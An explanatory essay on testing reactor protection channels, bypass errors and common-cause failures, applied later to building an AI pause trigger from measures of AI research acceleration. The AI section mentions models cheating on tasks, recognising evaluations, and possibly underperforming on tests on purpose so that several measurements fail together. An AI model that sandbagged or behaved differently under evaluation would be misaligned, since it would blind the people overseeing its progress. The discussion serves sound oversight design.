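To use the general result, a plant has to show that its equipment, procedures and operating record fit the model behind the report. The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station, Unit No. 1* (2017) describes how a South Carolina plant did this. Most of the plant's functions use 2oo3 logic, so its owner used the less favorable results. For two functions that the general report did not cover, the owner doubled some channel failure probabilities when the test interval went from three months to six, and tripled those for logic and relays when it went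 from two months to six.

The owner's total was 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or one additional case of core damage in 500,000 reactor-years. A quarter of it comes from a single signal, for low water in a storage tank. The owner counted the 1985 changes as zero, saying they had not been based on this kind of risk analysis. The owner also did not subtract any benefit from the reduced time under test, so the total omits effects that would raise it as well as effects that would lower it.

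The NRC has three requirements for time limits. First, the plant must calculate the added risk, both averaged over the year and during the outage. Second, it must identify combinations of equipment that staff should not take out at the same time. At Millstone, for example, staff may not take out auxiliary feedwater equipment while a trip breaker is out for maintenance, because that equipment would be needed if the reactor failed to trip. Third, the plant must reassess the risk whenever other equipment unexpectedly fails.

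Plants that adopt the longer test intervals must also check that their setpoints leave enough margin for instrument drift. A channel that drifts for six months may end up further from its setpoint than one that drifts for three.

### Letting plants set their own intervals

Many plants can now change test intervals without asking the NRC each time. Under an industry program called Initiative 5b, a plant keeps the tests in its license conditions but moves most of the intervals into a program that it controls. Nguyen and Kitzmiller, who work for Westinghouse, describe how the plant then justifies a longer interval.

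If the plant's risk model includes the equipment, analysts calculate the change in how often core damage and large early releases of radioactivity are expected. If it does not, they can argue from the equipment's function or make a deliberately pessimistic estimate, which must stay below 10⁻⁷ a year for core damage and 10⁻⁸ a year for large early releases. They also consider the cumulative effect of all the test intervals the plant has changed.

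Analysts then repeat the calculation with both the equipment's failure probability and the common-cause contribution tripled. This check is sensible because small errors in estimating common-cause failures can outweigh everything else. A plant may still go ahead if the new result exceeds the limits, as long as the original estimate does not and a review panel has other reasons for confidence. Monitoring after the change is therefore important, but common-cause failures are so rare that one plant may run for years without learning that its estimate was too low.

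### Digital systems that test themselves

When the NRC accepted WCAP-15376, it warned that the analysis might not apply to digital systems more complex than Eagle-21. Such systems can check themselves far more often than a technician could. For the faults they catch, the test interval *T* is close to zero, and so is the time in bypass.

Westinghouse has offered this as a reason to drop manual tests altogether. Shakun (2023), in *Advanced Logic System® v2 Platform Elimination of Technical Specification Surveillance Requirements*, or WCAP-18810, sets out the method for a system built on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task. The proposal, which depends on NRC review, covers four kinds of check:

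- comparisons of readings between channels
- tests with an artificial signal in each channel
- tests of the voting logic
- measurements of response time.

Calibration and tests of the trip devices, such as the breakers, would continue.

Shakun argues that fewer manual tests would keep all channels in service longer and give people fewer chances to make mistakes. A plant would first have to list the ways its whole system could fail and match each one to a self-test. Any failure that no self-test covers would still need a periodic manual test. Shakun examines undetectable failures separately for ten types of circuit board.

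Even a small gap in coverage can matter over a long period. Suppose, using invented numbers, that self-tests catch 99 percent of the 0.08 hidden faults a year and staff repair those within eight hours. If quarterly manual tests find the rest, the channel's unavailability is about 0.00017, nearly 60 times lower than the 0.01 without self-tests. If no test finds the rest for 20 years, the average unavailability over that time is about 0.008, almost as high as without self-tests. This is why the faults that engineers fail to list are the main concern.

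*State Transition Modeling of Automatic Periodic Surveillance Test Logic for Plant Protection* (Jhee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a South Korean design in which a processor tests its own trip comparisons in a 2oo4 system. Earlier automatic testers in South Korea needed an operator to start them, and staff generally had to bypass the channel. The new design starts its own tests at set intervals and labels each test signal, so the result goes to a maintenance panel and never reaches the vote.

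For a setpoint that follows reactor power, the processor creates a test value by multiplying the difference between the setpoint and the current reading by a factor above 1, then adding the result to the reading. If power is at 90 percent, the setpoint is 100 percent and the factor is 1.2, the test value is 90 + 10 × 1.2, or 102 percent. The comparison should then signal a trip.

This test cannot detect a wrong setpoint. The processor calculates the test value from its stored setpoint, so if that setpoint is wrongly 110 percent, the test value rises to 114 percent and the channel still passes. Any self-test that takes its expected answer from the same mistaken specification as the protection logic has this problem.

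Self-tests also miss faults in equipment they don't exercise. The Korean test signal enters after the transmitter and stops before the vote, so it cannot reveal a blocked pressure line or a jammed breaker. Comparing channels can reveal drift in one transmitter, but not if all four drift together. The self-test circuits can also fail, so NRC guidance calls for periodic checks that they are running, and Shakun would rely partly on operators' rounds and engineers' reviews of system health.

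Jhee and colleagues have so far shown their design only in simulation, where the model passed through every state and transition they had defined. This suggests the test sequence runs as intended, but it doesn't show what share of real hardware faults the test would catch.

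## Carrying out a test in bypass and the errors to guard against

The order of the steps matters when a technician tests a channel by hand, because the equipment is protecting a running reactor. An example is the quarterly functional test of one high-pressure channel in a 2oo4 function, with the setpoint at 2,385 psig.

### The test in order

Staff first compare the four pressure readings and check that none of the other three channels is bypassed, tripped or broken. A second missing channel would leave only a 2oo2 vote during the test. If another channel had already tripped unnoticed, any slip that tripped the tested channel would shut down the reactor.

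Next the technician bypasses the channel and confirms with the control room that the correct one is bypassed. The technician has to do this before sending the test signal, because a high signal in a channel still in the vote counts as a vote to trip.

In the test that Eide and colleagues describe, a switch connects the channel's input to a pair of test jacks in place of the transmitter and connects the bistable's output to a lamp. The technician raises the signal until the lamp shows that the bistable has switched, then records the value. If the transmitter sends 4 milliamps at 1,700 psig and 20 at 2,500, the setpoint of 2,385 psig corresponds to 17.7 milliamps. A bistable that switches at 17.8 milliamps would trip the reactor at 2,390 psig, 5 psi above the setpoint.

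The technician should record that value before adjusting anything, because it shows how far the channel has drifted since the last test. During a routine test in 1975 at Nine Mile Point Unit 1 in New York, a device tripped at 3.25 psig instead of within 0.053 psig of 3.5 psig. According to the plant's *Licensee Event Report*, staff could find no apparent reason for the drift.

The technician repeats the test for each trip function that the channel feeds. To restore the channel, the technician lowers the signal so that the bistable resets, reconnects the transmitter and compares its reading with the other three. It is safe to remove the bypass only after these steps, because the channel could otherwise rejoin the vote while still sending a trip signal.

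The last step is to verify that the channel's vote counts again. Indicator lights help, but a more direct check is to trip the channel once more with the bypass off and watch its relay drop out in both logic trains. While the channel is tripped, the other three form a 1oo3 vote. At the earlier example rate of 0.3 spurious trips a year, one minute in that state carries about a six in ten million chance of a spurious trip, which seems a small risk to take to confirm that the channel works.

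### What the other tests find

The functional test covers only the middle of the channel. Eide and colleagues list three other regular tests, at the intervals below:

| Test | Interval | What staff do | Faults it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel check | 12 hours | Compare the channel's reading with what they expect | A transmitter that has failed outright or drifted a long way |
| Functional test | 3 months | Feed in a rising signal after the transmitter | A stuck or drifting bistable, or a faulty processing module |
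| Calibration | 18 months or each refueling | Check the transmitter against a known input | A transmitter that reads wrongly |
| Response-time test | 18 months or each refueling | Measure the delay between a change in input and the channel's response | A channel that trips at the right value but too slowly |

A transmitter stuck at the normal pressure of 2,235 psig may go unnoticed until the next calibration. It can pass the channel check because its reading agrees with the others as long as the pressure stays steady. It also passes the functional test because the test disconnects it.

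Such faults can matter even if they are rare. Suppose a channel develops 0.08 hidden faults a year, and one in ten is of this kind. With calibrations every 18 months, these faults add 0.008 × 1.5/2, or 0.006, to the channel's unavailability. The other nine-tenths, which quarterly tests catch, add 0.009, so a tenth of the faults accounts for 40 percent of the unavailability from hidden faults.

Staff test the rest of the system separately. For each logic train, a semi-automatic panel tests every combination of channel inputs but does not test the breaker coils. To test a trip breaker, staff first test and close a second breaker that carries the current around it. The other train can open this second breaker as well as its own, so it can still shut down the reactor. Staff also move each cluster of control rods slightly every month and time its full drop at each refueling.

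### The bypass equipment at Comanche Peak

Miller describes two versions of the permanent equipment for Comanche Peak, one for the neutron-flux channels and one for channels such as pressure, temperature and flow. Both supply a "no trip" signal in parallel with the channel's own output, so the logic keeps receiving that signal even when the bistable trips.

To bypass a flux channel, the technician turns a key switch from "normal" to "bypass enable". A light comes on if the panel has power. The technician then sets a locking toggle switch for the function under test, and a second light shows that the function is in bypass. For a pressure channel, the technician unlocks the cabinet door and turns a switch inside, and a light on the circuit card goes out.

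In the flux panel a lit lamp means that a function is bypassed, but in the pressure cabinet it means that the channel is in service. A technician who uses both has to remember the difference. A burned-out lamp in the pressure cabinet makes a working channel look bypassed, which is a safe mistake, but in the flux panel it makes a bypassed function look normal.

The control room gives a second indication of a bypass through four alarm windows, one for each protection set (the group of equipment that holds one channel of each 2oo4 function). A lit window shows which set has a bypassed channel, but not which function the channel belongs to. If two windows light up, operators have to find out whether staff have bypassed two channels of the same function or channels of two unrelated functions.

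The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.47 explains when a plant should have such an alarm. It calls for automatic indication in the control room if a bypass meets three conditions:

- It disables a redundant part of the protection system, or of the systems that support it or that it controls.
- Staff expect to use it more than once a year.
- They expect to use it when the plant normally needs the affected system.

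A quarterly test at power meets all three.

The flux panel can't bypass anything if it has no power or its circuit breaker is open. If power fails in either version during a test, the bypass ends and the channel returns to the vote. The channel may then call for a trip, because the technician is still feeding it a test signal, but one vote out of four doesn't shut down the reactor.

Wear seems unlikely to be a problem. Westinghouse operated the flux panel's switches and relay 300 times, enough for quarterly tests over 60 years with a 25 percent margin. It also tested the new equipment in simulated earthquakes.

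### Why the NRC ruled out jumpers

In 1989 the NRC extended its 1985 ban on disconnected leads and jumpers (temporary wires across the contacts) to routine tests of the signals that start emergency equipment.

The rules on bypasses suggest why jumpers are banned. IEEE-279 requires the control room to display a deliberate bypass for as long as it lasts, and the plant to control who can use it. A jumper doesn't set off an alarm or need a key, and the technician has to pick the right terminals and remember to remove the wire afterward. A power failure would end a bypass at Comanche Peak but would leave a jumper in place.

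A jumper wire can disable a trip while everything appears normal. Combustion Engineering's *Part 21 Report* (1995) describes a trip-unit assembly that the company had supplied with a permanent jumper across the contacts for high containment pressure. The jumper prevented a valid signal from starting a reactor trip. This was an equipment defect, but a test jumper forgotten in the same place would have the same effect.

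### False signals while a channel is in trip

Westinghouse plants without permanent bypass equipment must still test channels in trip. Entergy's *Automatic Reactor Trip as a Result of Meeting the Trip Logic* (2014) describes how a false signal during such a test shut down Indian Point Unit 3 in New York on August 13, 2014. At 8:50 a.m., with the reactor at full power, technicians began an eight-hour calibration of a pressurizer pressure channel. Pressure also affects the overtemperature ΔT trip, which protects the fuel from overheating, so the procedure required channel I of that function to be in trip too. The technicians left that channel in trip while they took an approved break. This was normal practice because resetting the channel and tripping it again carried its own risk. At 11:57 a false spike lasting no more than 30 milliseconds tripped one of the other channels, and the reactor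 shut down.

Entergy couldn't tell which of the three channels had spiked, so it replaced the bistables in all of them. It found signs of a loose wire or a faulty card but had not established the root cause by October. Managers planned to tell technicians to keep breaks short when a channel is in trip, although Entergy acknowledged that the reactor would have tripped even if the technicians had not taken a break. Temporary changes to the quarterly tests would address the problem more directly by keeping the logic relays energized while a channel was in trip, which in effect bypasses the channel.

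Entergy considered Unit 2 safe from this problem because its channels had a bypass feature for testing. But Unit 2 had tripped earlier during channel work, on August 31, 1999. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Mis-steps at Indian Point Nuclear Plant* reports a false voltage spike on channel 4 while technicians were maintaining channel 3. In a letter to the plant's owner, the NRC (1999) noted that unexpected interactions between systems had complicated the event.

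A trip during a test can also spread to another reactor, as the NRC's *Reactor Trips at Turkey Point Units 3 and 4* (1979) describes. On August 3, 1979, staff at the Florida plant were testing channel C of a 2oo3 temperature function on Unit 4 when a false signal on channel A tripped the reactor. The unit lost its outside power while its startup transformer was down for maintenance. Equipment that manages the emergency generators then disconnected nonessential loads, including the rod-position indicators for both units. Without that indication, Unit 3 automatically cut turbine power. Its coolant pressure rose with neither pressurizer spray valve available, and it tripped too.

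One of those spray valves had a makeshift controller taped to the top of a control-room console. The NRC blamed the lack of proper procedures for changes like this and told all plants to establish and follow such procedures. It also noted that a more secure power supply for the rod-position indicators would have prevented the disturbance at Unit 3.

### Errors in using a bypass

Testing in bypass avoids many of these trips but allows other mistakes. The table shows how those mistakes affect a 2oo4 function with equipment like Comanche Peak's.

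| Error | Effect on the vote | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Technician bypasses the wrong channel | 2oo3 at first, then 1oo2 when the test signal trips the intended channel | The wrong alarm window lights, then the channel under test calls for a trip |
| Staff bypass two channels at once | 2oo2 | Two alarm windows light |
| Technician leaves the bypass in place | 2oo3 until someone notices | The alarm window stays lit after the test |
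| A bypass contact does not return | 2oo3, although the switch is at "normal" | A status light may show it, or the channel's vote fails to reach the logic in a check |
| Staff make the same calibration mistake on all four channels | Still 2oo4, but every channel trips at the wrong value | Perhaps not until someone checks with different equipment or recalculates the setpoint |

During a surveillance test on March 28, 1978, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio mistakenly bypassed channel 3 of the system that starts emergency equipment and reset its trip module, according to the plant's *Licensee Event Report* (1978). A channel in that state cannot vote to start the equipment.

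The NRC's *Event Notification Report for April 27, 1999* (1999) describes a double bypass at a two-unit plant. Operators switched one emergency diesel generator's controls to bypass when another generator was already bypassed. They noticed immediately and reversed the mistake in less than a minute. Operators could make the same mistake with trip channels.

At Comanche Peak, preventing a double bypass depends on controlling the keys and following procedures. Miller acknowledges that staff could otherwise bypass more than one protection set at a time. Combustion Engineering's interlocks, which block a second bypass of the same measurement, protect better against mistakes by a hurried or confused technician.

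Curtiss-Wright sells a portable box that plugs into one channel's cabinet and can bypass up to ten trip functions there. Powering the box sets off an alarm. When the technician unplugs the cables, nothing that could hold a bypass remains connected to the trip circuit. If a plant kept only one box, staff could not use it to bypass two channels at once.

A stuck contact is harder to guard against. The most serious single failure Miller identifies is a channel that stays in bypass while the indications show it has returned to service. Staff might then bypass a second channel to test it, which would disable a 2oo3 function and reduce a 2oo4 function to 2oo2.

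Miller's argument that staff would detect the stuck contact from a status light isn't convincing for a failure in which the indications are wrong. The possibility of such a failure is a good reason to make the restored channel vote once before moving on to the next channel.

The report also contradicts itself on accidental bypasses. Miller writes that a single faulty contact could bypass a pressure channel and that staff would notice the unlit lamp at the next test, but elsewhere writes that no credible single failure could put a channel into bypass. If the first statement is right, a channel could be out of the vote for up to three months unless someone happened to look in the cabinet.

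Automatic tests can check that a result belongs to the right channel or function. In the South Korean design that Jhee and colleagues describe, the processor accepts a test result only if its label matches the selected measurement and differs from the previous result's label. This keeps the processor from recording an old result, or one from another measurement, as a pass.

### One mistake on four channels

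Calibration mistakes are dangerous because staff may repeat them on every channel. Suppose the gauge that technicians use to calibrate the pressure transmitters reads 25 psi too low. The transmitters will then read 25 psi too low as well, and all four channels will trip at 2,410 psig instead of 2,385. Channel checks will not reveal the error, because the four readings agree. Functional tests will not reveal it either, because they start downstream of the transmitters.

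Wrong settings inside the electronics can have a similar effect. The NRC's *Nonconservative Errors in Overtemperature Delta-Temperature (OTdT) Setpoint caused by Improper Gain Settings* (August 1991) warned the owners of all Westinghouse reactors about wrong gain settings in the circuits for the overtemperature ΔT trip. Gain is the amount by which a circuit amplifies a signal. This trip calculates its setpoint from several signals, so a wrong gain can shift the setpoint, and the NRC was concerned about shifts in the unsafe direction.

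The mistake can also be in the original setpoint calculation. Combustion Engineering's *Report of a Deviating Condition in a Reactor Trip Function* (1996) describes a high-power trip whose original setpoint might not have fully allowed for effects on the calibration of its neutron detectors, so the reactor could have tripped at too high a power. If all the channels take their setpoint from the same calculation, they can all pass their tests with the wrong setpoint.

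Maintenance can damage redundant parts in the same way. Eide and colleagues report that after a 1989 error damaged both driver cards at one plant, a new card design made such damage less likely and plants improved their maintenance procedures.

A simple defense against a faulty gauge is to calibrate two channels with one gauge and two with another. If only one gauge is wrong, two channels still trip at 2,385 psig, which is enough for a 2oo4 vote. Operators may also notice the error in a channel check, because the two pairs read 25 psi apart. But if staff bypass one of the two correct channels for a test, the reactor will not trip until the pressure reaches 2,410 psig.

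## Finding separate measurements for an AI pause trigger

A reactor's pressure channels all measure the pressure of the coolant, but an AI pause trigger has no equally definite quantity to measure. Its purpose would be to stop AI systems from speeding up AI research so much that people can no longer check one system before it helps build the next. At the extreme, an AI system would design and build its own successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

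A real demand for a pause would therefore depend on how fast AI systems are improving and on how much of their work people can still examine. Most available measurements cover only the speed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some oversight figures in September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work each week, and about 50 reach a human reviewer. These figures could become a channel only after someone decided what number would mean that oversight had failed.

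### Calls for a pause, and the objections

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026). The world lacks such tools, according to the letter's text in Fortune (2026). The number of signatures soon reached 1,224. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted a mechanism ready for later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

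Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement that progress may soon have to slow, but also that no single laboratory can risk slowing down first. Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one company would only change who leads. It wanted a verifiable way for several laboratories in several countries to slow down together, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

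On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to slow down so safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Others doubt that the danger is close. The investor Ben Horowitz said in October that four conditions for AI models to build improved successors were still unmet, EconoTimes reported in *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

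Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, comes closest to a numerical trigger. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with automation by AI as a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

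But reaching the threshold doesn't start a pause. Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. The threshold also requires both conditions, so wrongly judging either one unmet could block it, much as one stuck channel blocks a 2oo2 vote. None of these proposals puts several separate measurements to a vote.

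### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gives AI agents tasks and compares the results with the time that skilled people need for the same tasks. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which in simplified form is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

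METR can measure a model's horizon only if it has tasks longer than that horizon, and in 2026 it began to run out of them. Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* gave METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

The reading that METR published the same month for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was even harder to use. METR estimated the horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating, and called none of the three robust. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. A trigger with a setpoint of 40 hours, or one working week, would have tripped at 71 hours but not at 11.3.

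The pressure transmitters in the earlier example read up to 2,500 psig, comfortably above the setpoint of 2,385. A time-horizon trigger needs similar headroom, which means timing people on tasks that take them weeks. METR's latest work suggests that this headroom is getting harder to provide. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in November that public models' AI research abilities are also getting harder to measure.

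Even within its range, the horizon is a rough number. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If those times were all wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so a setpoint on the doubling time would be less sensitive to these errors than one on the number of hours. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

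The horizon may also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI systems completed much shorter tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messier. A channel with this fault would tend to signal a pause too early.

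### The slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Its index uses a curve of the form

benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all of these together from a large table of results, so it can compare models that took different tests. When models master one benchmark, a harder one can take over, which gives the index a longer range than any single test.

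A pause trigger would use the slope, which is how many points the best score gains in a year. Epoch AI put this at about 14 points a year since September 2024, using data up to the start of September 2026.

A change in slope takes time to detect. If the pace doubled from 14 points a year to 28, the best score would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months and 7 points above it after six. If each model's score were uncertain by 3 points (an invented figure), the change would be hard to tell from chance for most of the first six months. That delay might be acceptable if the pace doubled and then held steady, but not if it kept increasing.

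Unreleased models add a further delay because a public index cannot include them. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. Three of these models had finished training between July and October. Since October 2025, the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

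In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that, on released models alone, one could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. METR's estimate also depends on which models it includes. It drops to 1.4 with every developer's models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across other choices in the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR says the drop to 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

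A trigger with a setpoint of 2 would not have tripped at either 1.9 or 1.4, but at a lower setpoint the choice of models could decide the vote.

### The share of AI research that AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures AI's role in its researchers' work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model rated the result on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely by itself.

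Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading, or level AL4, means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. Claude did none of the work entirely alone, but more than 90 percent was at least a collaboration between people and AI. EconoTimes was still reporting the August figure in mid-October.

The index is useful because it may rise before benchmark scores show faster progress, but choosing a setpoint is difficult. Suppose Claude did the 26 percent instantly and people did everything else at their old speed. The research would take 74 percent of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). By the same arithmetic, the pace would double when the index reached 50. But AI also speeds up work it doesn't lead, so the pace could double well before then.

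The share also depends on how Anthropic counts tasks. If researchers split one job into ten small ones and hand nine to Claude, Claude leads more tasks even if the research goes no faster. An important task that people still do can hold back everything else. In June The Next Web reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude was writing so much of the code.

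### The measured acceleration of research

Direct estimates of acceleration are the closest measure of what a trigger should detect, and they changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. According to thezvi, the estimate at that time was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

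Six weeks later, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

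METR's finding does not necessarily contradict the system card. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. Cotra still thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the policy requires only that overall progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause. The disagreement is partly about what the threshold means, and people would have to settle that before building a trigger on it.

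The confidence interval also makes it hard to tell whether the company is above or below the threshold. A log-normal distribution fitted to the upper half of METR's interval gives roughly a 40 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. A channel with this much error would need a setpoint of about 1.4 to be nearly certain of tripping whenever the true pace had doubled. It would then often trip when progress was well short of double.

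When readings are this close to a limit, the company's own judgment can affect whether the limit counts as crossed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of that report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but says those models may already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

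METR says its estimate could be wrong in either direction. Benchmark scores have sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects, so the estimate could be too low. It could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow and makes any later pace look fast.

Other ways of estimating the speed-up give very different numbers, partly because they measure people's work instead of the models' progress. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, and inferred that each researcher's output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagree, and the inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the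 old.

Cotra tries to connect the two kinds of estimate. To double overall progress without faster growth in computing power, the research that makes training more efficient would have to go two to three times as fast. If labor and the computing power for experiments matter equally, effective labor must be multiplied by the square of that speedup, or four to nine. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates a multiple of about ten, close to the staff's answer of 12.

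That agreement is weaker than it looks. If we ignore that ideas get harder to find, a twelvefold rise in labor speeds up this research by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, when labor and experiments each have a weight of 0.5. If labor's weight is 0.3, the speed-up is only about 2.1. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

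A controlled experiment would be better evidence, but METR's attempt at one became unreliable. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that compared software developers working with and without AI. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. They were probably the ones AI helped most, so the trial likely underestimated the speed-up. This kind of trial becomes less reliable as the speed-up grows, which is when accuracy would matter most for a pause trigger.

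### What the measurements share

A vote among these four measurements would have the same weakness as the reactor channels that failed together from a common cause. The R&D Automation Index and the AECI scores behind METR's estimate both come from Anthropic's private records. If the company misdated its older models or left out a type of work, both readings could be wrong.

Claude also helps to produce both measurements. For the index, it rates its own part in Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models during the assessment, and METR used them mostly to analyze data, according to Bot Mutiny.

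Using another company's model as the rater would help less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when the models came from different companies. Knight and Leveson found the same tendency in programs that people had written separately.

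Different benchmarks can be wrong for the same reason. Models may see public test problems during training and score well from memory. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems, in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems before. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently during it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that the best models of that time could often tell a test from ordinary use, though not as well as people could. A model that deliberately did badly on tests would lower the time horizon, the Epoch index and AECI together.

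The table lists the main things that more than one measurement depends on.

| Shared source | Time horizon | Epoch index slope | R&D Automation Index | Measured acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private records | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude as rater or analyst | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scores on tasks with checkable answers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Methods from Epoch AI | No | Yes | Yes, the AL0 to AL5 scale | Yes, through AECI |
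| METR's methods and judgment | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Measured acceleration shares at least one source with each of the other three measurements. The Epoch index depends on test scores, as the time horizon does, and has the same developer as the R&D Automation Index. Only the time horizon and the R&D Automation Index share no source, so the four measurements provide at most two independent channels. The time horizon has also reached the end of its scale, so of these two only the R&D Automation Index is still working properly.

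If the borrowed AL scale is treated as harmless, the Epoch index could replace the time horizon, but there would still be only two separate measurements. Both would also depend on Anthropic's decisions about which of its models outsiders may test.

Anthropic's records feed two of the four channels, so in a 2oo4 vote, one error in them could produce both of the votes needed for a pause. An error could also prevent both votes, and a pause would then require votes from both the time horizon and the Epoch index.

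### Outside evaluators inside the laboratories

The most direct way to get a separate channel is to let outsiders measure progress from inside a laboratory. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. METR's visit to Anthropic was not part of that commitment. ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work had begun well before the commitment.

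Still, the visit is the best available trial of the idea. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR had already tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risks of AI agents inside those companies, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The longer visit to Anthropic let METR disagree publicly with the company about how close the company's models had come to the threshold.

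But METR relied on benchmark scores, surveys and records that Anthropic had collected, and Anthropic withheld some information that it considered too sensitive. In a reactor, this would be like connecting a second bistable to the same transmitter. The second bistable can reveal a fault or a wrong setpoint in the first, but neither will trip on a rise in pressure that the transmitter doesn't register.

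To add a real channel, the evaluators would need their own tasks that the laboratory had never seen, and the right to run them on every internal model as soon as it finished training. They would also need direct access to logs, so that company staff did not choose the data for them. These changes would remove the dependence on Anthropic's records, though a model that recognized tests could still mislead the evaluators.

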